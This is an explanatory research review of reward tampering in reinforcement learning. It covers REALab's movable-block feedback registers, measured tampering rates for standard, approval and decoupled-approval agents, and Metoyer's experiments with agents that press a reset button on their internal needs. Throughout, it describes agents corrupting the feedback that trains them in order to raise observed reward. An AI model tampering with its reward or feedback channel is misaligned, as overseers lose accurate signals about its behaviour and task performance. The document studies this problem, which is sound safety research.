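Here c_s is a fixed amount that depends on the state but not on the query. The second state in the example above has c_s = 10.

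According to Everitt and colleagues, REALab is based on the corrupt-reward Markov decision process, the earlier model behind the proof about mirror worlds. REALab's newer model adds queries and feedback other than rewards.

### Registers, meters and feedback providers

REALab uses simulated physics in place of an explicit formula for the corruption function c. It stores values in registers, which are objects in the simulated world that represent a value as a physical property, such as the distance between two blocks. The feedback provider writes d to a register, and the agent learns from whatever value the register holds when it is read, which depends on where the blocks have ended up. In the earlier chore chart example, the parent is the provider and the chart is the register.

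Uesato and colleagues gave some of their agents a query register, which passes the agent's proposed action to the feedback function. The agent could presumably disturb this register too, and the feedback would then be for an action it hadn't proposed. REALab also has meters, which take measurements in the simulated world.

Kumar and colleagues divide the work between two roles. The environment designer builds the world, including the task and the registers. The agent designer chooses the learning algorithm and the feedback function δ, so δ is not among the components that define the decision process. Two agent designers can work in the same world, one sending rewards and the other demonstrations, and the experimenter can compare their agents by the same true reward.

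This split prevents the agent designer from avoiding the problem by connecting the learning algorithm directly to the true reward, as they could in an ordinary simulator. In REALab, a solution has to work with feedback that the agent can disturb, as it would if the feedback came from people or from a computer within the agent's reach. Uesato and colleagues trained some agents with direct access to the true reward or to uncorrupted demonstrations for comparison, and marked them as such in their results.

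### How the two-block register works

The register in these experiments consists of a base block and an offset block, and its value is the position of the offset block minus the position of the base. To write a value, the provider puts the offset block at that distance from the base's original position. For example, if the base is at 0 and the reward is 1, the provider puts the offset block at 1 and the agent reads 1 − 0 = 1.

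The agent can falsify the reading by moving either block, but the effects last for different lengths of time:

| What happens | Base | Offset block | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider writes a reward of 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent then pushes the offset block to 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| The provider writes the next reward, again 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The agent then pushes the base to −12 | −12 | 1 | 13 |
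| The provider writes the next reward, which is 0 | −12 | 0 | 12 |

Moving the offset block makes only one reading wrong, because the next write puts the block back in the right place. Moving the base has a lasting effect, because the provider keeps placing the offset block as if the base were still at 0, so the agent reads 12 more than it should at every step from then on.

If an episode lasts 100 steps and the agent moves the base at step 20, it collects an extra 80 × 12 = 960 points over the remaining 80 steps. Pushing the offset block once from 1 to 12 gives the agent 11 extra points. To get a similar benefit from the offset block, the agent would have to push it again after almost every write.

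These amounts are large compared with the rewards for the task. In Unlock Door, the main task that Uesato and colleagues used, a small apple is worth 1 point. A large apple is worth 10, but it lies behind a door that opens only when the agent stands on a sensor, and collecting it ends the episode. The best plan without tampering is therefore to collect the small apples first and the large one last. An agent that has moved the base to −12 has a reason to leave the large apple, the most valuable part of the task, uncollected, because taking it would earn 10 points but give up 12 for every remaining step.

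The direction of the push also matters. If the agent knocks the base to +12, every later reading is 12 too low. An agent that bumps into the blocks at random will sometimes lower its observed reward, so it has to learn which way to push as well as where the blocks are. In the tomato-watering gridworld, the agent only has to step onto the bucket tile.

Moving the base adds a constant to the feedback (c_s = 12), which is the kind of corruption that Uesato and colleagues assume in their proofs. If the agent instead pushes the offset block to 12 after each write, the original feedback is lost, because the reading is 12 whether the provider sent 1 or 5. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that REALab doesn't satisfy their assumption, so their experiments test whether decoupled approval works under conditions that the proofs don't cover.

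### How three kinds of agent treated the blocks

Kumar and colleagues describe how three agents behaved in REALab after learning from rewards, demonstrations and value advice. The companion paper by Uesato and colleagues gives more detail on each kind of agent.

The agent trained on observed rewards tampered with them at the expense of the task. It moved a single block to a position that increased its observed reward and neglected the apples, and Uesato and colleagues counted tampering in 78% of its episodes on Unlock Door. The scale of its returns was roughly 300 times that of an agent trained on the true reward, and Uesato and colleagues believe this larger scale made its training unstable. The theory predicts this tampering for an agent that maximises the sum of its observed rewards, because a few steps spent moving a block can raise those rewards for the rest of the episode.

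The value-advice agent was less predictable. It gathered apples as intended until it came across a register, threw the register to get a high reading, and then went back to the task. Uesato and colleagues also show such an agent spinning around while carrying a register. It tampered whenever its route to the apples took it past a register, but it didn't go looking for one.

This agent picks the action with the highest expected score and ignores all later feedback, because value advice already includes an action's long-term consequences. Suppose the provider gives 0.3 for a step towards an apple and −0.2 for grabbing a register, and that grabbing the register adds 12 to the reading. When the register is within reach, the agent compares 0.3 with 11.8 and grabs it. One step earlier, walking towards the register would not have raised the reading immediately, so the agent would have preferred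 the step towards the apple.

The same reasoning can explain why the agent goes back to collecting apples. Once the base has moved by 12, every action scores 12 points more, so the step towards the apple scores 12.3 and still beats any action that the provider rates lower. The agent has a reason to keep handling the register only if it can push the reading up further, which might be why one agent carried it around.

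Kumar and colleagues' value-advice agent is therefore harder to classify than the agent that learned from rewards. It does most of its job, so an experimenter who looked only at the apples might miss the tampering. Looking one step ahead also protects the task only if tampering takes several steps. Uesato and colleagues point out that practical agents would probably choose among larger actions, such as instructions to a lower-level controller. A single instruction could then cover both the trip to the register and the throw, and even an agent that looks one step ahead would have an incentive to choose it.

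The provider of the advice also matters. On Unlock Door, the provider was a neural network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the same task with secure rewards, and it was not designed to discourage tampering. On a second task, Seek-Avoid, in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones, they trained the provider with a penalty for tampering. The value-advice agents mostly left the registers alone on this task, which Uesato and colleagues attribute to the provider. They calculated the penalty by comparing the true reward with the observed reward, which is possible in a simulator but often would not be where the true reward is unknown.

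With demonstrations, the provider sends the expert's action as a whole number, and the agent learns to copy it. If 2 means "turn left" and 3 means "turn right", a knock that moves the base from 0 to −1 makes every "turn left" arrive as "turn right" for the rest of the episode. The same shift does no lasting harm to value advice, because it raises every score equally. An agent that copies demonstrations gains nothing from a higher number, so it has no obvious incentive to cause the shift.

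Uesato and colleagues tested two ways of learning from demonstrations. In offline imitation, the expert controls the figure throughout training. In DAgger, the learner chooses 90% of the actions, and the expert supplies the correct action at each step. Both methods did well when the demonstrations bypassed the registers. When the demonstrations passed through them, returns fell to roughly half for DAgger and a quarter for offline imitation. Kumar and colleagues describe the effect on the demonstration agent as milder.

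Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the design of the register, because random actions often displaced a block and left a constant error for the rest of the episode. The offline imitation result supports this, since the learner took no actions during training and so could not have falsified the demonstrations itself. The low returns therefore show that a fragile feedback channel can ruin learning even when the agent gains nothing by corrupting it, but they are poor evidence that imitation creates an incentive to tamper.

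### What the blocks capture and what they leave out

The main advantage of the design is that tampering is ordinary physical behaviour. The agent moves blocks with the same controls it uses to walk around and collect apples. The designers also didn't have to list the ways to tamper in advance. Agents found that they could push one block to a chosen place, throw a register or carry it with them. In a gridworld with one tamper tile, by contrast, an experimenter can only observe whether and when the agent uses the tile.

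The physical design also allows accidents, persistent damage and partial tampering, all of which seem likely in real feedback systems. However, accidents are hard to tell apart from learned tampering.

REALab lets the agent tamper with only part of the reward process. In the experiments by Uesato and colleagues, the feedback provider was a program. The agent could falsify the provider's message or, with some designs, the query that it answered, but it could not sway the provider's judgement through flattery or threats. Their formal model is broader. It covers, for example, a personal assistant that regularly asks its user for a satisfaction rating and learns to shift the user's preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If the original user would have given 3 points and the changed user gives 5, one can treat 3 as the feedback sent and 5 as the feedback observed. REALab can represent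 such a change in the user only through its two blocks.

The registers are a crude substitute for human feedback because each holds only one number at a time, whereas a person can explain what was wrong, answer follow-up questions or notice something strange. Richer feedback might be harder to falsify consistently, but it might also give the agent more ways to influence the person.

The registers are also much easier to reach than most real feedback systems. The agent can pass them on its usual route to the apples, whereas altering a reward stored on a company's servers might require getting past passwords and monitoring.

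One reader of the team's LessWrong post thought that making feedback part of the world could lead to many desirable behaviours, but was "somewhat nervous" about relying on a handwritten model of what reliable feedback is. REALab's designers know which reading is correct because they built the register and can compare its value with what the provider sent. With a human supervisor, it may be unclear whether a changed opinion is corrupted feedback or a better-informed view.

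Kumar and colleagues hope that REALab can serve as a unit test for tampering incentives, similar to the small checks programmers use to confirm that one part of a program works as intended. If an agent fails the test by abandoning apples to move blocks, the designer of its learning algorithm has good reason to expect similar tampering wherever an agent can reach its feedback. Passing is weaker evidence, especially for an agent that looks one step ahead, because moving the registers away from its route could be enough to make a failing agent pass.

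### Release and reuse

REALab runs on a DeepMind platform based on Unity, a commercial game engine. The team called it "our internal platform" in a LessWrong post. The code does not appear to be public, though probably not for lack of suitable tools. One day after the REALab paper came out, DeepMind (2020) described a way to package its Unity environments for release, but it may not have applied this method to REALab.

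No other team appears to have published experiments in the simulator. Outside researchers can check the proofs and rebuild a two-block register from the description, but they can't easily rerun the original agents or test how much the results depend on where the blocks are placed. Training also takes more compute than in a gridworld. Uesato and colleagues ran most of their agents for about 100 million steps, compared with 1 million for the agents in the tomato garden.

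REALab's theory has been used more widely than the simulator itself. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compares feedback on the steps of a solution with feedback on the final answer, and cites both REALab papers for the formal argument about tampering. It treats decoupled approval as a particularly pure form of feedback on the process, because the outcome of an action cannot directly determine the feedback on it. It also considers detecting and penalising tampering instead, but objects that this works only for tampering that people can detect. Its maths problems have no equivalent of REALab's blocks or registers, so they do not test the argument about incentives.

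## Measuring how often trained agents tamper

The most detailed measurements of tampering in REALab come from the Unlock Door task, where small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple behind a door is worth 10 and ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues trained several kinds of agent on this task and reported, for each, the share of episodes in which the agent tampered and its mean true return.

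### How the researchers counted tampering

Most of the agents trained for 8 hours, or about 100 million steps, on two cores of a specialised machine-learning processor. The standard reinforcement-learning agent, which learned from the observed reward, trained for 24 hours. Once an agent's performance had levelled off, the researchers fixed its policy and averaged its results over 5,000 episodes. The rates therefore measure how often agents tampered after training, not how often they tampered during it or how long they took to discover that they could.

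The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the corruption, the gap between the feedback sent and the feedback observed, exceeded 10 at any point. An agent that knocks a block once can therefore have the same tampering rate as one that carries it around for the whole episode.

### Rates and returns on Unlock Door

Some of the agents learned from approval, which works like value advice. A trained network scores each action, and the agent looks only one step ahead. The approval score is the network's estimate of the return after that action, minus its average estimate over all available actions. If the estimates for three actions are 14.2, 14.0 and 13.8, the approval scores are 0.2, 0 and −0.2.

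An ordinary approval agent receives a score for the action it has just taken. A decoupled agent receives a score for a second action, drawn independently from the same policy, so a false score doesn't favour the action that caused it over others. Uesato and colleagues tried both versions with Q-learning and with policy gradients, which directly raise the probability of actions that scored well.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
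|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| No-tampering baseline | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

A return of 14.8 corresponds to collecting the large apple and about five small ones. The standard agent earned the equivalent of one small apple per episode. Since the large apple is worth 10, this agent can have collected it in at most 10% of its episodes.

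The standard agent's mean return of 1.0 is too low for it to have worked honestly in the 22% of episodes without tampering. If it had matched the baseline in those episodes, they would have lifted its mean return to at least 0.22 × 14.8, or about 3.3. Instead, they can have earned at most 1.0 / 0.22, or about 4.5 points on average. The agent may have headed for the blocks and failed to move them, or moved them too little to pass the threshold. Either would fit Kumar and colleagues' report that the agent went straight to the registers and ignored the apples.

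Among the approval agents, more tampering did not always mean a lower return. The ordinary policy-gradient agent tampered in 18% of its episodes and earned 13.4, while the decoupled Q-learning agent tampered in 12% and earned 11.9. An agent loses little true reward if it throws a block on its way to an apple and then carries on, so an experimenter who looked only at returns would have preferred the agent that tampered more.

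Tampering also does not account for everything the Q-learning agents lost. Even if the ordinary approval version had earned nothing in the 26% of episodes in which it tampered, its other episodes would have averaged 9.5 / 0.74, or about 12.8, which is still 2 points below the baseline. Some of the shortfall must come from elsewhere, such as errors in learning or corruption below the threshold.

Standard reinforcement learning and approval Q-learning differ in both the feedback the agent receives and how far ahead it looks, so either or both could explain the drop from 78% to 26%. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) varied only how far ahead the agent looked, in a gridworld where it could block a camera with one box and then collect the reward for a second box. Given the same approval feedback, an agent that looked one step ahead did not learn to block the camera, while agents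 that looked further ahead did.

The comparison between ordinary and decoupled approval is cleaner, since the agents in each pair use the same learning method and the same approver. Decoupling cut the tampering rate by 14 percentage points with Q-learning and by 12 with policy gradients. The Q-learning version of decoupling also corrects the size of its updates. Without this correction, the agent tampered in 19% of episodes and earned 10.2, about halfway between the ordinary and decoupled versions.

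### What the 6% baseline contains

The baseline agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate consists of accidents. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered in about 300 of every 5,000 episodes, which is no more than the baseline, though it would look like a failure if compared with zero. Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, also called this agent's tampering accidental in the Alignment Newsletter, his weekly summary of research.

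The two agents learned by different methods, which weakens the evidence from their matching rates. The baseline agent used a form of Q-learning and looked many steps ahead, while the decoupled agent used a policy-gradient method. Uesato and colleagues did not report results for a policy-gradient agent whose approval bypassed the blocks, so nobody knows how many accidents that method produces on its own. If such an agent had accidents in only 3% of episodes, half of the decoupled agent's 6% would need another explanation. The standard agent is easier to compare with the baseline agent, because the two used the same learning method and differed in where their reward came from.

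Differences in episode length can also distort the comparison. On Unlock Door, an agent ends the episode by taking the large apple, so an agent that avoids this apple spends more steps near the blocks. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 1,000 at every step, about 6% of 60-step episodes would count as tampering, compared with 18% of 200-step episodes. Accidents alone could hardly explain the 78% rate, since episodes would have to last about 1,500 steps, but they could affect the smaller differences between approval agents. Measuring tampering per step would avoid this problem.

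Metoyer (2026) ran into a similar difficulty in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, which used a gridworld where the agent has to find a key and open a door. Pressing a free reset button gave the agent extra reward without progress on the task. Metoyer decided in advance to treat more than one press per episode as a sign of tampering, and the trained agents had medians of 46 to 48 presses. But an agent acting at random would also exceed one press in a long, failed episode. In the last tenth of training, the trained agents pressed the button on only 7.9% of steps, compared with 14.3% for an agent choosing at random among its seven actions.

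The 7.9% press rate is far above Metoyer's other baseline, in which the button did nothing and agents with the same reward pressed it on 0.004% of steps by the end of training. The working button changed what the agents learned, but the press rate doesn't show whether they had learned to seek it out or had learned very little and were still acting partly at random. Metoyer concluded that the threshold was too low and relied on task performance instead. The agents' average success rate over training was 0.829 without the working button and 0.136 with it, across 20 training runs per condition.

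Even accidental tampering can matter outside the simulator. The Alignment Newsletter points out that REALab undoes the effects of tampering at the end of each episode, whereas many real systems would have no such reset. If each accident left a lasting error that nobody repaired, a 6% chance of an accident per episode would give the register about a 50% chance of being intact after 11 episodes and a 5% chance after 50. This overstates the danger for a two-block register, because the next write repairs an error caused by the offset block. But a learning algorithm that merely avoids reinforcing the mistake would do little for a system that had already rewritten its own reward function.

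### Why the threshold matters

Uesato and colleagues needed a threshold above zero so that noise in the physics simulation wouldn't count as tampering. They chose 10, which equals the value of the large apple, the largest reward in the task. An agent that shifts the base block by 9 and leaves it there for 100 steps can therefore collect 900 extra points without the episode counting as tampering, whereas a shift of 11 that lasts one step does count.

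The threshold is especially lenient for the approval agents, so the reported rates may miss some of the corruption that affected what these agents learned. Approval measures how much better an action is than the average, and moving one step closer to an apple may change it by only a fraction of a point. A false reading of 5 could then be larger than every true difference between actions, yet the researchers would not count it.

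The threshold may also count episodes in which the agent lowered its own observed reward. The researchers describe their measure as the discrepancy between the feedback sent and the feedback observed, which suggests that a block knocked the wrong way counts too. A drop of 12 in observed reward is corrupted feedback, but the agent has no incentive to cause it. Separate rates for corruption that raised and lowered the observed reward would help distinguish accidents from tampering, because accidents should produce some of each, while an agent that tampers for reward should mostly raise it.

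The paper gives no rates for other thresholds. The exact choice would not matter if an agent's rate stayed near 12% at thresholds of 5, 10 and 20, but a rate of 40% at a threshold of 5 would lead to a quite different conclusion about the agent.

The result for standard reinforcement learning probably depends least on this choice. If the factor of roughly 300 between the agent's observed returns and the baseline's applies to whole episodes, the agent observed about 4,400 points per episode (300 × 14.8), while its true return was 1.0. With corruption of less than 10 per step, it would have needed more than 440 steps in every episode to reach that total. It seems more likely that the agent moved the blocks far past the threshold.

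### How much two training runs can show

Each result is the average of two training runs with different random seeds, which affect how an agent starts and what it happens to try. The main uncertainty is whether another training run would produce a similar agent. The researchers measured each finished agent quite precisely, since 5,000 test episodes give a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points for a rate of 6%.

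Uesato and colleagues say that tampering rates varied by less than 3% between runs for every agent except the standard one. The standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes on average, but its rate varied by 20% across three runs, they believe because its observed returns were so large. Even a run 20 points below the average would have tampered in 58% of episodes, nearly ten times the baseline rate. The 78% is therefore only a rough estimate, but the variation does not change the conclusion that standard reinforcement learning led to tampering on this task. An agent penalised by a learned tampering detector still tampered in 84% of episodes.

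The variation matters more for the decoupled Q-learning agent, whose rate of 12% is twice the baseline. The Alignment Newsletter suggests that this difference could be noise. If "less than 3%" means percentage points, two runs that average 12% must both lie above 10.5%, and two baseline runs that average 6% must both lie below 7.5%. The runs therefore don't overlap, which counts against the suggestion, but two runs can easily be more alike than the runs in a larger sample, and nobody has published a third run. Uesato and colleagues think the difference may be real and suggest that the correction to the updates works less well with neural networks than in theory.

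Returns on this task varied by less than 1 point between runs. The ordinary and decoupled policy-gradient agents scored 13.4 and 13.7, a difference within that variation. Decoupling therefore had no measurable effect on this agent's task performance, though it did reduce tampering. With Q-learning, the return rose from 9.5 to 11.9, which is more than the variation, so decoupling seems to have both reduced tampering and improved task performance.

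### A task where the approver had learned to avoid tampering

The researchers repeated the comparison on Seek-Avoid, the task for which they had trained the approver with a penalty for tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 68% | 1.6 |
| No-tampering baseline | 1% | 14.1 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 1% | 10.0 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 3% | 13.4 |
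| Approval, policy gradient | 1% | 14.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 1% | 13.7 |

Standard reinforcement learning again led to frequent tampering and a very low return. The approval agents hardly tampered, whether or not they were decoupled, so this task provides almost no evidence about decoupling. The decoupled Q-learning agent tampered most often of the four, but the 2-point difference is within the variation between runs. The low rates are probably due to the approver's training. An approver that gives low scores for grabbing a block may remove the incentive to grab one, or may only make tampering harder for the agent to discover.

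The 1% baseline on Seek-Avoid is less useful than the 6% baseline on Unlock Door. The researchers take their approval scores from the baseline agent's network, and on Seek-Avoid they trained that network with a tampering penalty. The 1% therefore probably describes an agent that had learned to avoid the blocks. They also mention that approvers trained without the penalty tampered often on this task, but they give no rate. If an agent with a secure reward and no penalty disturbed the blocks in 40% of its episodes, the incentive to tamper would account for 28 of the standard agent's 68 percentage points, rather than the 67 calculated from the 1% baseline.

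The returns are better evidence here. An agent that merely bumped into blocks while collecting objects would still earn a good return, but the standard agent earned 1.6 when the baseline earned 14.1. A low return isn't enough to identify tampering either, because the ordinary Q-learning agent earned only 10.0 while tampering in 1% of episodes. It was also the only agent whose return varied by more than 1 point between runs.

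### Thousands of runs in small worlds

Training in a 3D simulator takes a lot of compute, which probably explains why the researchers did so few runs per agent. They could do many more runs in tabular worlds, which have so few states and actions that the agent can store a separate value for each combination. These worlds have no blocks, and the researchers specify the corruption directly.

The smallest of these is the two-state example in which the provider prefers the first choice by 1 point, but the second choice leads to a state that adds 10 to every reading. Uesato and colleagues ran each algorithm 100 times from random starting values and counted the runs in which it favoured the first choice on more than 80% of steps. No run with ordinary approval met this threshold under either learning method. With decoupled approval, 98% of Q-learning runs and 95% of policy-gradient runs met it.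 In the remaining policy-gradient runs, the starting values were so unfavourable that the agent never explored enough to learn.

Without the correction to its updates, decoupled Q-learning succeeded in only 15% of runs, because the agent draws its question and its action from the same policy. Suppose it prefers the second choice and picks it 90% of the time, both when it acts and when it asks. The average corruption is then 9 points, so questions about the first choice return 10 on average and questions about the second return 9. The agent's estimate for the first choice rises only slowly towards 10, because the agent asks about that choice just 10% of the time.

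When the estimate for the first choice overtakes the estimate for the second, the agent switches to the first choice and the average corruption falls to 1. Questions about the first choice now return about 2. The agent asks about it nine times in ten, so its estimate drops quickly, while the estimate for the second choice stays high because the agent rarely updates it. The agent soon switches back. The researchers saw this pattern of slow rises and sudden falls in their runs. Their correction makes updates larger for questions the agent seldom asks. Both estimates then change at the same average rate, and the estimate for the first choice can stay higher.

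This failure would be easy to miss in a single experiment because the result depended on the starting values. When these values made tampering unlikely at first, the uncorrected version often learned the intended choice.

The researchers also generated 1,000 random worlds, each with ten states and four actions, and made the corruption larger than the rewards. In each world, a Q-learning agent first learned the task without corruption and then supplied the approval. They counted a policy-gradient agent as successful if its true return exceeded 80% of what the Q-learning agent earned, which served as a no-tampering baseline. The decoupled agent succeeded in all 1,000 worlds and the ordinary approval agent in 35% of them. On average, the ordinary agent observed higher approval than the decoupled one but received less true approval, as expected if it sought out corrupted readings.

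The corruption in these worlds appears to be a fixed amount for each state, as the proofs for decoupled approval assume. The perfect score therefore confirms that the algorithm works under that assumption, but it is weaker evidence about movable blocks, which can corrupt feedback in other ways. The 35% also shows how small experiments can mislead, since a researcher who tested ordinary approval in just one of these worlds would have had about a one-in-three chance of picking one where it succeeded.

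## Checking whether tampering was the best policy or a failure of learning

An agent may tamper because tampering brings more observed reward than any other policy. In the tomato garden, for example, using the bucket brings more observed reward than watering. But training can also get stuck on a tampering policy even though the agent would have received more observed reward by doing its task. The tampering rate can be the same in both cases.

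An experimenter can tell the two apart by computing the best policy for the observed reward and comparing its return with the agent's. In the earlier example, honest work earned 50 points per episode, so an agent that settles at a switch worth 80 is maximising its reward, while one that settles at a switch worth 40 has failed to learn. Better training would probably help the second agent, but it would also make an agent more likely to find a switch worth 80.

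Leike and colleagues sorted their gridworlds in a similar way. They call a gridworld a specification problem if the observed reward differs from the hidden performance function, and a robustness problem if the two are identical. Rainbow's whisky drinking is a robustness problem. Even in a specification problem, the best policy for the observed reward can still do the task. In that case, an agent that gives up the task has failed to maximise its reward.

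Metoyer built a world of this kind in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a preprint from November 2026.

### Needs that the agent can reset

The experiments use two MiniGrid tasks. In DoorKey, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In KeyCorridor, it has to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball within 270 steps. In both tasks, the agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch of the grid and chooses among seven actions. The true reward is the task reward, which is 1 − 0.9 × t/T for success at step t, where T is the time limit, and 0 for failure.

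Metoyer added a second reward, modelled on hunger. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, had proposed that animals find an outcome rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its ideal state. They call the distance from that state the drive. Metoyer's agent has three needs: to explore, to grasp and to open. Each starts every episode at 0.5, grows by a fixed amount g per step and stays between 0 and 1. A new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1, while picking up an object or changing the state of a door clears the corresponding need. The drive D is the sum of the squared needs, and at each step the agent receives

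satiation reward = D before the step − D after the step.

The agent trains on the sum of the task reward and the satiation reward. MiniGrid's seventh action, "done", does nothing in either task, so Metoyer could use it as the tamper action. In the tampering runs, this action resets all three needs to zero, and the agent receives the resulting fall in drive as reward.

Metoyer classifies the reset as input tampering because the reward function takes the needs as input. The needs were meant to fall when the agent explored, picked something up or opened a door. The reset breaks that connection, even though the needs exist only as numbers in the program and the agent arguably doesn't falsify any reading of the world.

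### Why the needs can pay at most 0.75

The starting drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Suppose it falls to 0.40, rises to 0.60 and ends at 0.10. The agent receives 0.35, −0.20 and 0.50, which add up to 0.65, exactly the difference between the first drive and the last. The same cancellation happens over any number of steps T:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75.

This sum telescopes and the drive can't fall below zero, so no policy can collect more than 0.75 from its needs in one episode, however often it presses the reset.

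A second press mostly returns the reward the agent has just lost. At a growth rate of 1/160 per step, each need reaches 0.0625 ten steps after a press if nothing else relieves it, and the drive is about 0.012. By then the agent has lost about 0.012 in small negative rewards, and pressing again returns that amount.

The cap also holds with discounting. If γ is the discount factor, the satiation return becomes

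D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + … + γ^{T−2}D_{T−1}) − γ^{T−1}D_T.

Everything after D₀ is a deduction, so the total still can't exceed 0.75. An agent can keep the deductions small by reducing its needs early and keeping them low. Keramati and Gutkin proved a general version of this result. Without discounting, total reward depends only on the first and last internal states. With discounting, the policy that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its ideal state, with earlier deviations counting for more.

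A similar cancellation occurs in potential-based reward shaping, which adds rewards to speed up learning without changing which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these rewards add the same constant to every policy's return, so an agent gains nothing by going in circles. This requires a fixed value at the end of the episode, usually zero. Metoyer's reward doesn't quite fit this pattern, because the final drive can vary and a high drive slightly lowers the reward on every step. A press can therefore raise the return slightly.

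### A solving run earns more than the cap

An episode that fails the task earns no task reward, so its total return is at most 0.75. Finding one route that solves the task and earns more than 0.75 is enough to show that giving up the task is a mistake.

The median shortest solution in DoorKey takes 17 steps. Suppose the agent presses once and then follows a route of that length, while its needs grow by 1/160 per step. The task reward is about 0.97. Even if nothing else relieves its needs, each grows to only 17/160, or about 0.11, which gives a final drive of 0.03. The satiation rewards then total 0.72, and the whole episode earns about 1.7. With Metoyer's discount factor of 0.99, it earns about 1.5, which is still twice the cap.

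Metoyer checked this on 200 layouts of each task by finding the shortest solution and replaying it in the real environment. At every growth rate used in the tampering experiments, every layout had a solution with a discounted return of at least 1.46. Faster growth narrows the gap because the needs climb while the agent walks. At a growth rate of 1/20, which Metoyer used only without the reset, the shortest route in DoorKey earned no more than 0.75 on 35 of the 200 layouts. Dropping the key once and picking it up again raised the return above the cap on all of them.

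On a smaller 7-by-5 board without the need to explore, Metoyer also computed the best policy, which does tamper. At a growth rate of 1/160, it presses once at the start and then goes to the goal, and at 1/40 it presses twice. Pressing is therefore an instrumental goal in the sense that Everitt and colleagues use, but it gains only 0.012 at the slower rate and 0.048 at the faster one. An experimenter who checked only whether the best policy tampers might wrongly blame the incentive when an agent gave up the task.

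### What the trained agents did

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO compares the result of each action with the predicted result, and often rescales the differences within each small batch of experience, a step called advantage normalisation. Metoyer ran DoorKey with and without this step, using 20 runs of 2 million steps for each setting. A run counted as solved if the agent's success rate averaged at least 90% over the last tenth of training.

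| Task | Need growth | Normalisation | Solved with a working reset | Solved without the reset | Solved with task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | on | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | on | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | on | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

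Agents with only the task reward have no needs, so the same DoorKey runs are the comparison for both growth rates. Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the reset and 71 of 80 without it.

The runs without normalisation are weaker evidence of harm than they look. PPO never learned DoorKey from the task reward alone in that setting, so the reset may only have removed the help the needs provided. With normalisation, the agents did worse than agents with no satiation reward, solving 1 of 20 runs instead of 11 in DoorKey and none instead of 20 in KeyCorridor.

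### Agents that acted almost at random

All 80 DoorKey agents with a working reset averaged more than 5 button presses per episode, Metoyer's threshold for repeated tampering, but this doesn't show that PPO had learned to press the button. Their episodes averaged more than 600 steps, and an agent choosing actions at random would press it about 91 times in 640 steps.

The policies were close to random. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and with seven actions it can't exceed ln 7, or about 1.95. The median entropy at the end of training was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four DoorKey settings with the reset, compared with 0.07 to 1.14 in the matching settings without it. The agents got the key in 73–92% of episodes, depending on the setting, but opened the door in at most 17%.

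Their pressing wasn't entirely random, though. At a growth rate of 1/160, they chose the reset on 6% or 10% of steps, depending on normalisation, below the 14% expected by chance. At 1/40, they chose it on 27% or 19% of steps. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task but did adjust how often it pressed according to how fast the needs grew.

Metoyer also replayed the trained agents on the 200 layouts. The agents collected 93–96% of the cap from their needs, but their total discounted return was about 0.7, less than half of what a solving route would have earned. This is the strongest evidence that they were not maximising their reward.

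A rough calculation suggests why training could stall there. An agent that picks each action with equal probability presses about once every seven steps on average. At a growth rate of 1/160, this alone earns it about 0.69 out of a possible 0.75 with discounting, so its needs provide almost no further learning signal.

Frequent presses also remove most of the guidance that the satiation reward had given agents towards the key and the door. Picking up the key gives a reward of about 0.25 when the need to grasp is at 0.5, but only about 0.002 seven steps after a reset.

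This doesn't explain why the agents did worse than those trained on the task reward alone. Metoyer suggests that the frequent rewards for pressing set the scale of each normalised batch, so the rare reward for reaching the goal carries too little weight. Metoyer says this explanation is untested, and switching normalisation off can't settle it, because agents trained on the task reward alone also fail without it.

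The training logs narrow down why the agents failed. All but one of the 80 DoorKey agents reached the goal at some point, and half had done so within about 27,000 steps, so almost none failed because they never found it. Metoyer had expected at least a fifth of the agents that later failed to have partly learned the task first, but only 7 of 77 had. Most reached the goal by chance and never learned to repeat it. The closest parallel Metoyer knows of is in language models, where training locked the models into locally rewarding strategies before they had found safer ones.

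An online essay, *Hedonic Loops and Taming RL*, argues that objectives an agent can satisfy are likely to be much safer than objectives it maximises, because a bounded goal that is fairly easy to reach gives the agent less reason to seek power. Metoyer's results don't contradict this, since the agents had no power to seek. But if the explanation above is right, the agents failed to learn partly because their needs were easy to satisfy.

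### Charging for each press

In a further experiment, which used DoorKey with normalisation and a growth rate of 1/160, Metoyer gave the agent a reward penalty for every press.

| Cost per press | Runs solved | Median share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% |

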